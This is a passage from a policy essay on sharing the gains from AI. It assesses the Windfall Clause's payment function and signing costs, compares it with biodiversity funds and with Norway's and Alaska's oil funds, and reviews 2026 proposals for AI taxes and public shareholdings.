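The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the company's profit. A company with profit equal to 1% of gross world product would owe 0.9% of that profit, and one with profit equal to 10% of gross world product would owe 18%.

Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, would have owed nothing that year because its profit was about 0.06% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only one company in the world, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, was above the 0.1% threshold. By 2025 four American technology companies had passed it.

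| Company and financial year | Profit before tax | Share of gross world product | Owed under the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, to December 2025 | $158.8 billion | 0.136% | $418 million |
| Nvidia, to January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.121% | $245 million |
| Apple, to September 2025 | $132.7 billion | 0.113% | $157 million |
| Microsoft, to June 2025 | $123.6 billion | 0.106% | $66 million |

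Together they would have owed about $890 million, or 11 cents for each person alive. Microsoft and Apple have each finished another financial year since then, but at a rate of 1%, an extra $10 billion of profit adds only $100 million to the total. Alphabet would have to earn more than seven times as much to reach the 20% band.

### How the function does against its own criteria

O'Keefe and colleagues set six criteria for a windfall function. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a signatory owes (transparency). The amount owed should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity) and be large enough to deal with the problems that motivate the Clause (adequacy). Signatories should start making small payments before any windfall (pre-windfall commitment). A company should always be better off earning more (incentive alignment), and signing should not put it at a serious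 disadvantage to its rivals (competitiveness).

The four companies' accounts show that transparency is harder to achieve than it seems. About $30 billion of Alphabet's profit came from outside its operations, mostly because its stakes in other companies had risen in value. On operating profit alone, it would have owed $120 million instead of $418 million. The measure of the world economy matters even more. Gross world product was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, but economists who adjust for lower prices in poorer countries put it above $200 trillion. Using the higher figure, none of the four companies would have owed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a designated body such as the World Bank supply the figure, but the World Bank publishes both measures, so the contract has to name the exact series.

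Whether the payments are adequate depends on who receives them. $488 billion a year would give about $49 to each of the roughly ten billion people likely to be alive in 2060. If it went only to the poorest billion, each would receive $488 a year, a large addition to many of their incomes.

The bands avoid sudden jumps in what a company owes. If a company owed 20% of its whole profit as soon as it passed 1% of gross world product, the dollar that crossed that threshold would cost it $234 billion. Under the actual function, that dollar costs 20 cents. But the function applies to each year separately, which gives a company a reason to move profits between years. With the world economy at its 2025 size, a company that earned 2% of gross world product in one year and nothing in the next would owe about $245 billion. If it could spread the same profit evenly over the two years, it would owe $21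 billion. Basing the obligation on average profits over several years would remove most of this incentive.

The function also collects very little if many companies share the gains from AI. Ten companies that each earned 0.5% of gross world product would owe $47 billion in total, while a single company that earned as much as all ten would owe $947 billion. That suits the purpose of O'Keefe and colleagues, who were worried about extreme concentration of wealth. If the main aim is for the poor to receive part of the gains, a lower threshold would be better, or one that applies to the signatories' combined profits.

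O'Keefe and colleagues also consider replacing profit with market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. Directors are unlikely to lower this on purpose because their shareholders would object. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

### What it costs to sign, and when

With the usual method of discounting, the expected cost of signing is:

expected cost = p × (D ÷ r) ÷ (1 + r)^(T − 1)

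Here p is the chance of a windfall, D is the yearly payment, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years until the first payment. Dividing D by r gives the value of a yearly payment that continues forever, and the last term reduces that value because the payments start later. The table uses the $488.12 billion payment and a discount rate of 10%.

| Years until the first payment | Cost at a 1% chance | Cost at a 10% chance |
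|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 20 | $8.0 billion | $80 billion |
| 10 | $20.7 billion | $207 billion |
| 5 | $33.3 billion | $333 billion |

O'Keefe and colleagues' discounting method would give lower costs than these, but the choice of discount rate affects the cost more. At 5%, a promise with a 1% chance of a windfall in 41 years costs $13.9 billion.

At a discount rate of 10%, the cost of signing grows by a tenth every year as the expected payment gets closer, even if the company's prospects do not improve. Suppose a board thinks the goodwill from signing is worth $1 billion. If it sees a 1% chance of a windfall, it should sign only if the first payment is at least 42 years away. If it sees a 0.1% chance, 18 years is enough. A board that expects extremely capable AI within ten years and thinks its own company might well build it is far from meeting either condition.

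O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a variation that asks less of companies that are more likely to win, but this cannot make a late scheme affordable. For a company with a 10% chance of winning in ten years, bringing the cost back down to $1.08 billion would require the distributor to accept about $2.5 billion a year instead of $488 billion.

However, a board that cares about the public could accept the $207 billion cost, because it is just under a tenth of what the company hopes to gain. The same 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year would be worth about $2.1 trillion, and the proportion is the same at every date and probability.

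### Whether the Clause would calm a race or make it worse

Companies may have another reason to sign if their rivals sign too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies that race to build transformative AI and can go faster by taking less care. In the model, a joint pledge can make the race safer and leave every company better off.

They start from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, is 0 if a company is as happy for a rival to win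 as to win itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Under a Windfall Clause, the winner donates part of the prize. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so companies have less reason to neglect safety. Bova and colleagues' main example has two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. Without a clause, the formulas give a 23% risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each company. If both pledge the whole windfall, neither gains anything by winning, so both choose full safety, and each receives whatever the donation is worth to it. Signing is therefore better for both if they value donating the money at least 58% as highly as keeping it.

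A company that cares only about profit would not come close to that. A laboratory whose founders sincerely want AI to benefit everyone might, especially if it had a say in where the money went. The size of the pledge also matters. If the two companies promised 10% of the prize, close to what the illustrative function takes from a $5 trillion profit, and valued the donation at 60%, the risk of disaster would fall only from 22.9% to 21.6%. The model is good evidence for a very large pledge among public-spirited companies, but it gives little reason to think the function O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would slow any company down.

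Bova and colleagues also find that signing becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because more companies join it. The companies then expect to gain so little without the Clause that they would sign it even if they cared less about the donation. Learning who is ahead usually doesn't change their minds. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway, since the Clause would only cost it money.

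Bova and colleagues conclude from this that an early pledge is credible. But their result covers only companies that consider withdrawing during the race. A company that has won and avoided disaster would be richer if it kept the money, but they assume that it pays. Their model therefore does not address the enforcement problems that Bridge and Leike raised.

The model also assumes that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects the willing companies, but it lets any one company, including a newcomer that nobody had invited to sign, block the scheme.

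Without that condition, investors' dislike of such promises, which helped to end OpenAI's profit cap, could make the race worse. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a rival that promised nothing could offer investors about 11% more from the same windfall. If the more careful companies signed and then ran short of money, they might cut safety spending to keep up. O'Keefe and colleagues say the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid creating perverse incentives.

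A reasonable compromise would be for the Clause to take effect once companies with, say, four-fifths of the computing power used for the most advanced AI have signed. No small company could then block it, and the signatories would not worry much about losing investors to the few that stayed out.

### Antitrust risk

A company's promise that depends on its competitors' promises may raise antitrust concerns. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or holding back production. A plain agreement to donate profits does neither, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that companies can work together on social responsibility without harming competition. In the 1960s and 1970s, members of an informal "5 percent club" of leading American companies each gave away 5% of their pre-tax earnings.

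The risk is higher for a clause that companies adopt in order to race less. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies that September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. The allegation is unproven, and a public statement of opinion is very different from a contract. But companies that signed a joint Windfall Clause would have a contract, and a plaintiff could cite any statements in which they had praised it for reducing competitive pressure.

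AI developers could lower the antitrust risk by having an independent body write a standard clause and collect the signatures, so that they don't need to meet or share their plans. They should also avoid any promise about how fast they will build or release AI. Making each signature conditional on the others would still carry the most risk, and supporters would be wise to ask the antitrust authorities about it first.

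### A levy on seeds that few companies owed

Two international funds already ask companies for a small percentage of what they earn from plants, animals and other living things. Both have collected far less than their supporters hoped.

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which took effect in 2004, lets plant breeders get seeds from a shared pool of public collections if they accept a standard contract. A company that sells a new variety containing this material, and prevents others from using the variety for research and breeding, owes 0.77% of the variety's sales (1.1% of sales after a 30% deduction). The money goes into a benefit-sharing fund for farmers in developing countries. If the company leaves the variety open to other breeders, payment is voluntary.

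The first payment of this kind came in 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable-seed company, paid about $119,000 for ten varieties. Governments have provided most of the fund's money. Norway, for example, each year gives an amount equal to 0.1% of the value of its seed sales.

Part of the delay was unavoidable, because breeding and testing a new variety can take more than a decade. But the contract, though legally binding, is also often easy to avoid, because it requires payment only in certain situations. A patent can trigger the payment, but the ordinary legal protection for new plant varieties usually doesn't, because it lets other breeders use the variety. A company can also breed from its own collection or get seeds from outside the pool.

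### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, tries to avoid this by not tracing individual products. It covers digital sequence information, which is genetic data from plants, animals and microbes held in public databases. Companies use this data to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. The fund asks larger companies in these industries for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company counts as large if its three-year averages exceed two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

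The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix of Britain gave $5,000, E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085, and TierraViva AI of Britain gave $1,000. Two others had pledged another $3,571. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that the fund held $997 at the end of 2025, after earning $7 in interest and paying a $10 administration fee.

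The main reason is that nobody has to pay. The convention invites governments to encourage contributions, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told reporters that no country has or is discussing a law to do so. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI pointed out that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A lone signatory to the Windfall Clause would face the same problem, except that a company contributing to the Cali Fund gives up the money now.

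Companies have given other reasons. They want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they want each country to accept the fund's certificate of payment, because some countries have their own rules on sharing benefits and a company could end up paying twice. An industry group, the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, says that low participation reflects doubts about the fund's design rather than a lack of commitment to nature. The group has an interest in saying so. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund*, report from documents that it had lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Still, the worry about paying twice is reasonable, and governments could fix the problem.

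Letting companies choose between profit and revenue also weakens the formula, because the fund will usually get the smaller of the two amounts. A company with a 10% profit margin would pay the same on either base. A drug company with a 30% margin would pay three times as much on profit as on revenue, so it would choose revenue. A young biotechnology company that was losing money would choose profit and pay nothing.

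Governments discussed these problems at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they agreed on all the major texts, unlike at the previous meeting, which ran out of time. During the talks, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers in a letter, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could choose to count only the products that use genetic data. Its draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the two rates and proposed a study of payments based on products and services. It also asked governments and companies what "direct and indirect use" of the data means, twenty months after the fund had started asking users to pay. Under the draft, the fund's committee could distribute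 money before the next meeting, in 2028, only if the fund had reached $150 million.

| | Illustrative Windfall Clause | Plant treaty | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Profit of 0.1% of gross world product | Sale of a variety that contains shared material and is closed to other breeders | Two of three limits on assets, sales and profit |
| Base | The whole company's profit before tax | Sales of that variety | The whole company's profit or revenue |
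| Rate | 1%, 20% and 50% in rising bands | 0.77% | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue |
| Must a company pay? | Yes, once it has signed | Yes, if its product meets the conditions | No |
| Result | No payments, because no company has signed | First company payment in 2018, about $119,000. Most of the money has come from governments | $7,085 by October 2026 |

A legal duty to pay would help the Cali Fund, but it would not make the forecast of $1 billion reliable. Producers had to pay the American windfall tax on oil, yet it raised $80 billion before income-tax deductions between 1980 and 1988, against a projected $393 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*.

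Drafters of a Windfall Clause will probably face the same request that came up in Yerevan, to count only the part of the business that uses the technology. Apple could argue that most of its profit comes from phones, and Alphabet that it made money from advertisements long before it had a chatbot. The argument is fair today, when much of their profit has little to do with AI. But as AI spreads through every product, nobody will be able to tell which profits came from it, and the company will be doing the calculation. It would be better to use the whole company's profit as the base and deal with the unfairness by subtracting a fixed amount, such as the company's average profit in the three years before it signed, adjusted for growth in the world economy.

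## Collecting and holding the money: pledge, tax or shareholding

A Windfall Clause binds only the companies that sign it. A government could instead set a threshold, base and rate in a tax law, or take shares in AI companies, which would avoid the need to calculate profits. It could then spend the money at once or keep it in a public wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state or the public.

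A company can make a pledge without a vote in any parliament, and it can promise the money to people in every country. A tax reaches companies that would never sign a pledge, and a legislature can raise the rate if the gains turn out larger than expected. Shares can be valuable before a company makes any profit, while a profit tax or a Windfall Clause collects nothing from a company that is losing money. OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth more than $1 trillion when they sell shares to the public, but both appear to have struggled to turn a profit, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026).

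A tax on profits resembles a shareholding. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a claim on taxable profits somewhat like that of an investor who owns 21% of a company's shares but cannot vote them. The main differences are when the public gets paid, who controls the company and how easily a later government can undo the arrangement. Norway and Alaska have decades of experience collecting and managing public money from oil.

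### How Norway collects and saves its oil money

Oil companies found Norway's first big offshore field in 1969. The state owned the oil and licensed companies to extract it. When oil prices jumped in 1973 and 1974, the companies stood to make far more than expected, so parliament added a special tax on their profits in 1975.

Today the ordinary company tax takes $22 of every $100 of oil profit. The special tax then takes $56, which is 71.8% of the remaining $78, and the company keeps $22.

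Companies still drill because the state shares their costs as well as their profits. They can deduct an investment from the special tax in the year they make it, and the state refunds the special tax value of a loss. The state therefore bears roughly 78% of the cost of a new well and takes 78% of what the well earns, so the tax usually doesn't stop companies from drilling a well that would be worthwhile without it.

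Norway also owns part of its oil industry. The state set up the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972 and still holds 67% of it. Since 1985 the state has also owned direct stakes in many fields and pipelines. It pays its share of the investment in each one and receives the same share of the income.

Norway puts all the state's net income from oil into a fund that parliament created in 1990. The fund invests only abroad, so that oil money does not overheat the economy at home and the country does not depend on a single industry. Under a rule from 2001, the government may on average spend only the return it expects the fund to earn after inflation. It first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The government can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom.

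The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen by Zuckerman's calculation. Norwegians receive three per cent of that, about $11,700 per person a year, as public services and lower taxes, not as a cheque. More than half of the fund's value has come from investment returns rather than oil.

Norway's spending rule is only a political guideline, but governments of different parties have broadly kept to it for 25 years. Chad had a stricter law but dropped its savings fund within three years of pumping its first oil. Norway was already a rich democracy with other tax revenue when its oil money arrived, which probably helped more than the wording of the rule.

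### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska sold drilling rights for $900 million in 1969 and spent the money within a few years. Many residents thought the state had wasted it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of certain oil revenues, mainly royalties, into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend what the fund earns but not the principal.

Governor Jay Hammond wanted the fund to pay residents a yearly dividend, partly so that they would defend it against politicians who wanted to spend it. The first version of the dividend gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 the state paid every eligible resident $1,000 instead.

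A state law set later dividends at about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. The state followed the formula until 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Since 2018 the legislature has also used the fund's earnings to pay for ordinary government services. Alaska has no personal income tax, so spending more of this money on residents' dividends now leaves less for schools and roads.

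The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill before the U.S. Senate, lists Alaska's recent dividends as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, paid in 1982, was also $1,000, which is about $3,300 in 2025 prices, so the 2025 dividend was worth less than a third as much.

Hammond's plan has protected the fund, which held more than $80 billion in 2025, but not the dividend. Anyone who wants money from AI to reach people directly should give the payment formula the same legal protection as the capital.

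### Whether people work less when they receive a dividend

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied how the Alaskan dividend affected employment. Nearly every Alaskan received it, leaving no suitable comparison group within the state, so they built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mix of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before 1982. They compared the two from 1982 to 2014, then repeated the exercise for each of the other states to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

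The share of Alaskans with a job differed from the synthetic state's by about 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, but that residents also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. In support of this, they found some signs of lower employment in industries that sell mainly outside the state and none in those that serve local customers.

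This is good evidence that a modest dividend does not cause people to leave work in large numbers. It is weaker evidence of the exact size of the effect, because Alaska is a single case and construction of its oil pipeline had disrupted the state's economy in the few years available for matching. A dividend of one or two thousand dollars is also far too small to live on, so the study is a poor guide to a basic income that would replace the wages of people who had lost their jobs to AI.

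### Proposals to tax AI companies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that governments will need to support a large part of the workforce for a long time if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments of their own.

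Amodei's best argument is that rapid growth would make this affordable. Governments normally worry that higher taxes will slow the economy, but if AI makes growth easy and jobs scarce, sharing the gains becomes the harder problem. Governments can also wait to impose a tax until there are gains to tax. Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out different measures for unemployment of 5%, 10% and unprecedented levels. It proposes new taxes, and perhaps a public wealth fund or shared ownership, only for the last of these.

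Waiting is sensible if governments can act quickly when unemployment rises. But Amodei himself complains that legislation takes years while AI changes in months. By the time unemployment rises, the companies would also have more money to fight a tax, as O'Keefe and colleagues warned.

The AI boom has already brought South Korea's government more tax than it expected from chipmakers such as Samsung and SK hynix. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed returning part of the gains to all citizens as a "national dividend". He argued that the gains "are not the result of any single company" (The Financial News, *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend*, 2026). AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* traces the idea to Norway's oil fund.

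The Korean share index fell 5.1% before partly recovering, according to Seoulz, and the president's office said Kim had given only a personal view. A dividend from taxes that companies already owe would not cost shareholders anything, so the fall is hard to explain if investors understood the plan. Some may have feared that a new levy would follow.

In August the government chose instead to invest the extra revenue through a new Future Fund, which would support young people, education, regional economies, AI projects and other industries (*Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom*, The Korea Times, 2026). In December the leader of the ruling party revived the idea of a dividend by proposing a "K-Bonus" for households. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that real household incomes were falling despite the boom. The opposition criticised the bonus,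 and a fiscal researcher said that the Future Fund could not finance it. The ruling party's policy chief suggested a supplementary budget.

### Proposals for the public to own shares

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI, including those who own no shares. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Moneywise, the fund would hold a wide range of investments, both in AI companies and in companies that use AI. The Decoder adds that returns would go directly to citizens, but that OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out who would pay for the fund.

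The case for shares is strongest if AI replaces most workers. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will then go mostly to whoever owns the machines, so more people need to be owners. Shares in AI companies would act as insurance, because they would be worth the most if wages fell the furthest.

President Trump also likes the idea of public shareholdings. In June he told reporters that the American public could become "partners" with AI companies, and that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, describes preliminary talks about a proposal for companies to hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns possibly paying for dividends to all households. Axios' *Trump* (2026) put the stakes under discussion at 1–5%.

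The public could obtain a shareholding through a pledge if AI developers donated shares. This could happen quickly and without a new tax, but a company that needs government contracts and permits may not feel free to refuse. No such plan is definite yet. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a personal newsletter, relays a July report that OpenAI had proposed donating 5% of its shares alongside other developers, and a later report that Sam Altman had privately rejected the idea. Trump told Time in an October interview that he "might" take a national stake.

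Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. His bill would require every large AI company to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 50%.

The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or the most heavily trained AI models. A company with other lines of business, such as Alphabet, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors could put workers' welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit. Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on payments to residents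 and on needs such as health care and housing.

Sanders argues that AI companies built their systems from the work of millions of writers, artists, scientists and others, who should share in the result. He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, which money alone would not allow. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) likewise argue that critics of public shareholdings overlook the civic benefits.

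When Sanders published the bill's text in June, Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Any bill that has not passed lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, so a new version would have a better chance of a hearing but would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

| Proposal | Where the money would come from | Status in early December 2026 |
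|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains, with shared ownership as an option if unemployment is unprecedented | Policy proposal |
| South Korean dividend | Extra tax revenue from the chip boom | Ruling party is pushing for it |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Idea for discussion |
| Trump's partnership | Shares that companies give voluntarily | Trump was undecided in October |
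| Sanders's bill | New shares equal to half of each company | Not law, and due to lapse in January 2027 |

### A government that owns what it regulates

Ma quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who wrote in June that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He feared that officials who own and control AI companies could use the companies' systems to watch people, rewrite history, enforce political conformity and reserve benefits for those who behave as the government wants. Sacks thought conservatives would be the victims, but people of any party could make the same argument about a government they distrust.

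Sanders's bill has some protections against this. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and they would have to publish their votes. But the president would appoint all seven, from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate. Half of the votes in every leading AI company is a great deal of power for any committee, and Sacks's warning is much more convincing against a stake of that size than against a 5% stake without votes.

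A smaller stake can still distort regulation. Suppose that everyone receives $820 a year from the fund and a safety agency delays a new AI system. If the delay cuts the companies' share prices by 10%, each person loses $82 a year. The public would then have a financial reason to oppose the rules that protect it, and voters in Alaska can get angry when their cheques shrink. Zuckerman warns that AI companies may want a wealth fund partly as insurance against regulation.

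The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, says the government might also protect the companies it owns from new competitors. In another article, it points out that the directors in Sanders's plan would have the same instructions while sitting on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but this ban would be hard to enforce when every director has the same goals. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) sees a risk of state control in both Trump's plan and Sanders's.

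Norway deals with this conflict partly by having a separate agency regulate the oil companies, including the one that the state controls. Its wealth fund also invests only abroad, so it never owns shares in a company that depends on Norwegian regulators. The fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any company, so it rarely has much influence over one. An American AI fund could copy the limit on votes, but if it invested only abroad, it would miss most of the companies whose gains it was meant to share.

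Sanders could reply that ordinary regulation has not given the public enough control over AI. If so, the more direct remedy is a law that lets an agency delay or block dangerous systems. The agency would not need to own shares, so it would not lose money by delaying or blocking one.

### Why AI companies are harder to tax than oil fields

Norway can take 78% of oil profits because a company that wants Norwegian oil has to drill in Norway. An AI company can move its legal home, staff and software, though large data centres are harder to shift. Under Sanders's bill, a company bought by a foreign firm would still count as American if its old shareholders held more than half of the new owner, or if managers ran the business mainly from the United States and it still had a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. The rule exempts companies with substantial business in their new home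 country, and it could not stop engineers from leaving to start a company abroad.

The cost of building AI makes a bigger difference. After the first transfer, the bill would require another free share for the government whenever a company issued a share to an investor or employee. Consider a company worth $90 billion, half of which the government already owns. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre:

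- If the data centre adds exactly $10 billion to the company's value, the company is now worth $100 billion.
- The government owns half of that, or $50 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion.
- The original private owners are left with $40 billion. They had $45 billion before.

The data centre would have to add $20 billion to the company's value, twice its cost, before the original owners broke even. The problem does not arise when a company pays for the data centre from its profits, because the government then bears half of the cost through its shares. But young AI companies rely heavily on selling shares to investors. The state pays for its part of the investment in a Norwegian oil field, and an AI fund should do the same whenever a company raises money.

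Oil also differs from AI in why a government needs to save. An oil field runs dry, so Norway converts part of its oil wealth into other investments that will last. AI profits could disappear within a few years because of competition, or they could grow for decades. A fund that sold some of its AI shares each year and bought a broad mix of investments would be better protected against a crash, but it would provide less insurance against a future in which AI companies take most of the world's income.

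### What $7 trillion in shares would pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimated in June that half of the companies would be worth about $7 trillion. At the bill's rate of 5%, the fund could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. A more cautious 4%, the rate that Norway first used, gives:

$7 trillion × 0.04 = $280 billion a year

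$280 billion ÷ 342 million residents ≈ $820 each

By the same calculation, voluntary stakes of 5% in these companies would pay about $82 each.

Share prices can fall a long way in a short time. AI shares sold off in the autumn of 2026, and much worse falls are possible. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78% in two and a half years.

| Value of the fund | Payout at 4% | Per resident |
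|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| $5.25 trillion, a quarter lower | $210 billion | $610 |
| $3.5 trillion, half as much | $140 billion | $410 |
| $1.54 trillion, 78% lower | $62 billion | $180 |

Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true in that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But residents who had come to rely on the payment would lose income, and tax revenue from the same companies would probably be falling too. The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value over twelve months. Averaging over five years would soften the loss, so that a drop of a quarter in the last year would lower the payment only from $820 to about $780.

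A harder problem is where the fund would get the cash. Under the bill, payouts cannot require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same dividends as the government, so the companies would have to pay out $560 billion a year for the fund to collect $280 billion. That is about as much as Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft together earned before tax in financial years ending between June 2025 and January 2026. Technology companies usually pay small dividends because they want to reinvest, and AI companies also have data centres to build.

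Cameron concludes that the government cannot both keep its votes and spend the money for long. This is right over several decades, but if the fund sold 4% of its shares each year, a 50% stake would still be about 33% after ten years. The $7 trillion is less certain, because investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors were allowed to put other goals ahead of profit.

### Combining a tax, a small stake and a pledge

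For the United States, a tax looks like the best main source of money. It brings in cash, does not put officials on company boards and can share the cost of investment, as Norway's does. A small non-voting stake would be a useful addition if companies handed it over early, because it would still provide a share of the gains if Congress later failed to pass a tax. The tax and shareholding plans would all pay the residents or government of one country, so they would do little for people elsewhere. A pledge is still the most practical way to promise those people a share of the gains.

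Drafters of a Windfall Clause need to plan for taxes and shareholdings too, because the Clause applies to profit before income tax. If the company in O'Keefe and colleagues' example earned $5 trillion and faced a 78% tax, it would pay $3.9 trillion in tax and $488 billion under the Clause, and keep $612 billion.

Once profit passes 10% of gross world product, the Clause takes half of each extra dollar. With the 78% tax added, the company would owe $1.28 on every extra dollar it earned, so it would be better off earning less or moving profits out of the company. If the government let the company deduct its Clause payment from its taxable profit, the tax would take 39 of the remaining 50 cents and the company would keep 11. A signatory cannot count on a future government to allow that, so the contract should calculate profit after any special tax on AI.

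## Sharing products and know-how instead of money

A distributor that receives money under a Windfall Clause can spend it only on things somebody is willing to sell. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which made difficult births much safer. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations, hiding them under surgical drapes during use. A Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, and forceps became standard within a decade. A share of the Chamberlens' fees would have done little for women elsewhere, because nobody would sell them forceps.

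Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its patent on the modern seat belt for free, much as the University of Toronto let August Krogh make insulin. One of Volvo's engineers had invented the belt in 1959.

When a technology is scarce, or its owner charges far more than it costs to make, people tend to gain more from the technology itself than from a share of the profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies as powerful as advanced AI. They expect that meeting this claim will take several methods, including open release of models and free access, but they don't work out the details.

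### AT&T's patents

Around 1950 the telephone company AT&T controlled 98% of American long-distance facilities, and its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Defense Department relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, and lobbied for the company. The case ended in January 1956 with a milder settlement.

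AT&T had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, and to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. This was a compulsory licence, an order that makes a patent holder let others use an invention, free or for a set fee. It covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's. It compared AT&T's patents with others from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups continued to be cited at similar rates until 1954, when AT&T proposed to license all its patents as part of a settlement. From 1955, AT&T's patents were cited more often.

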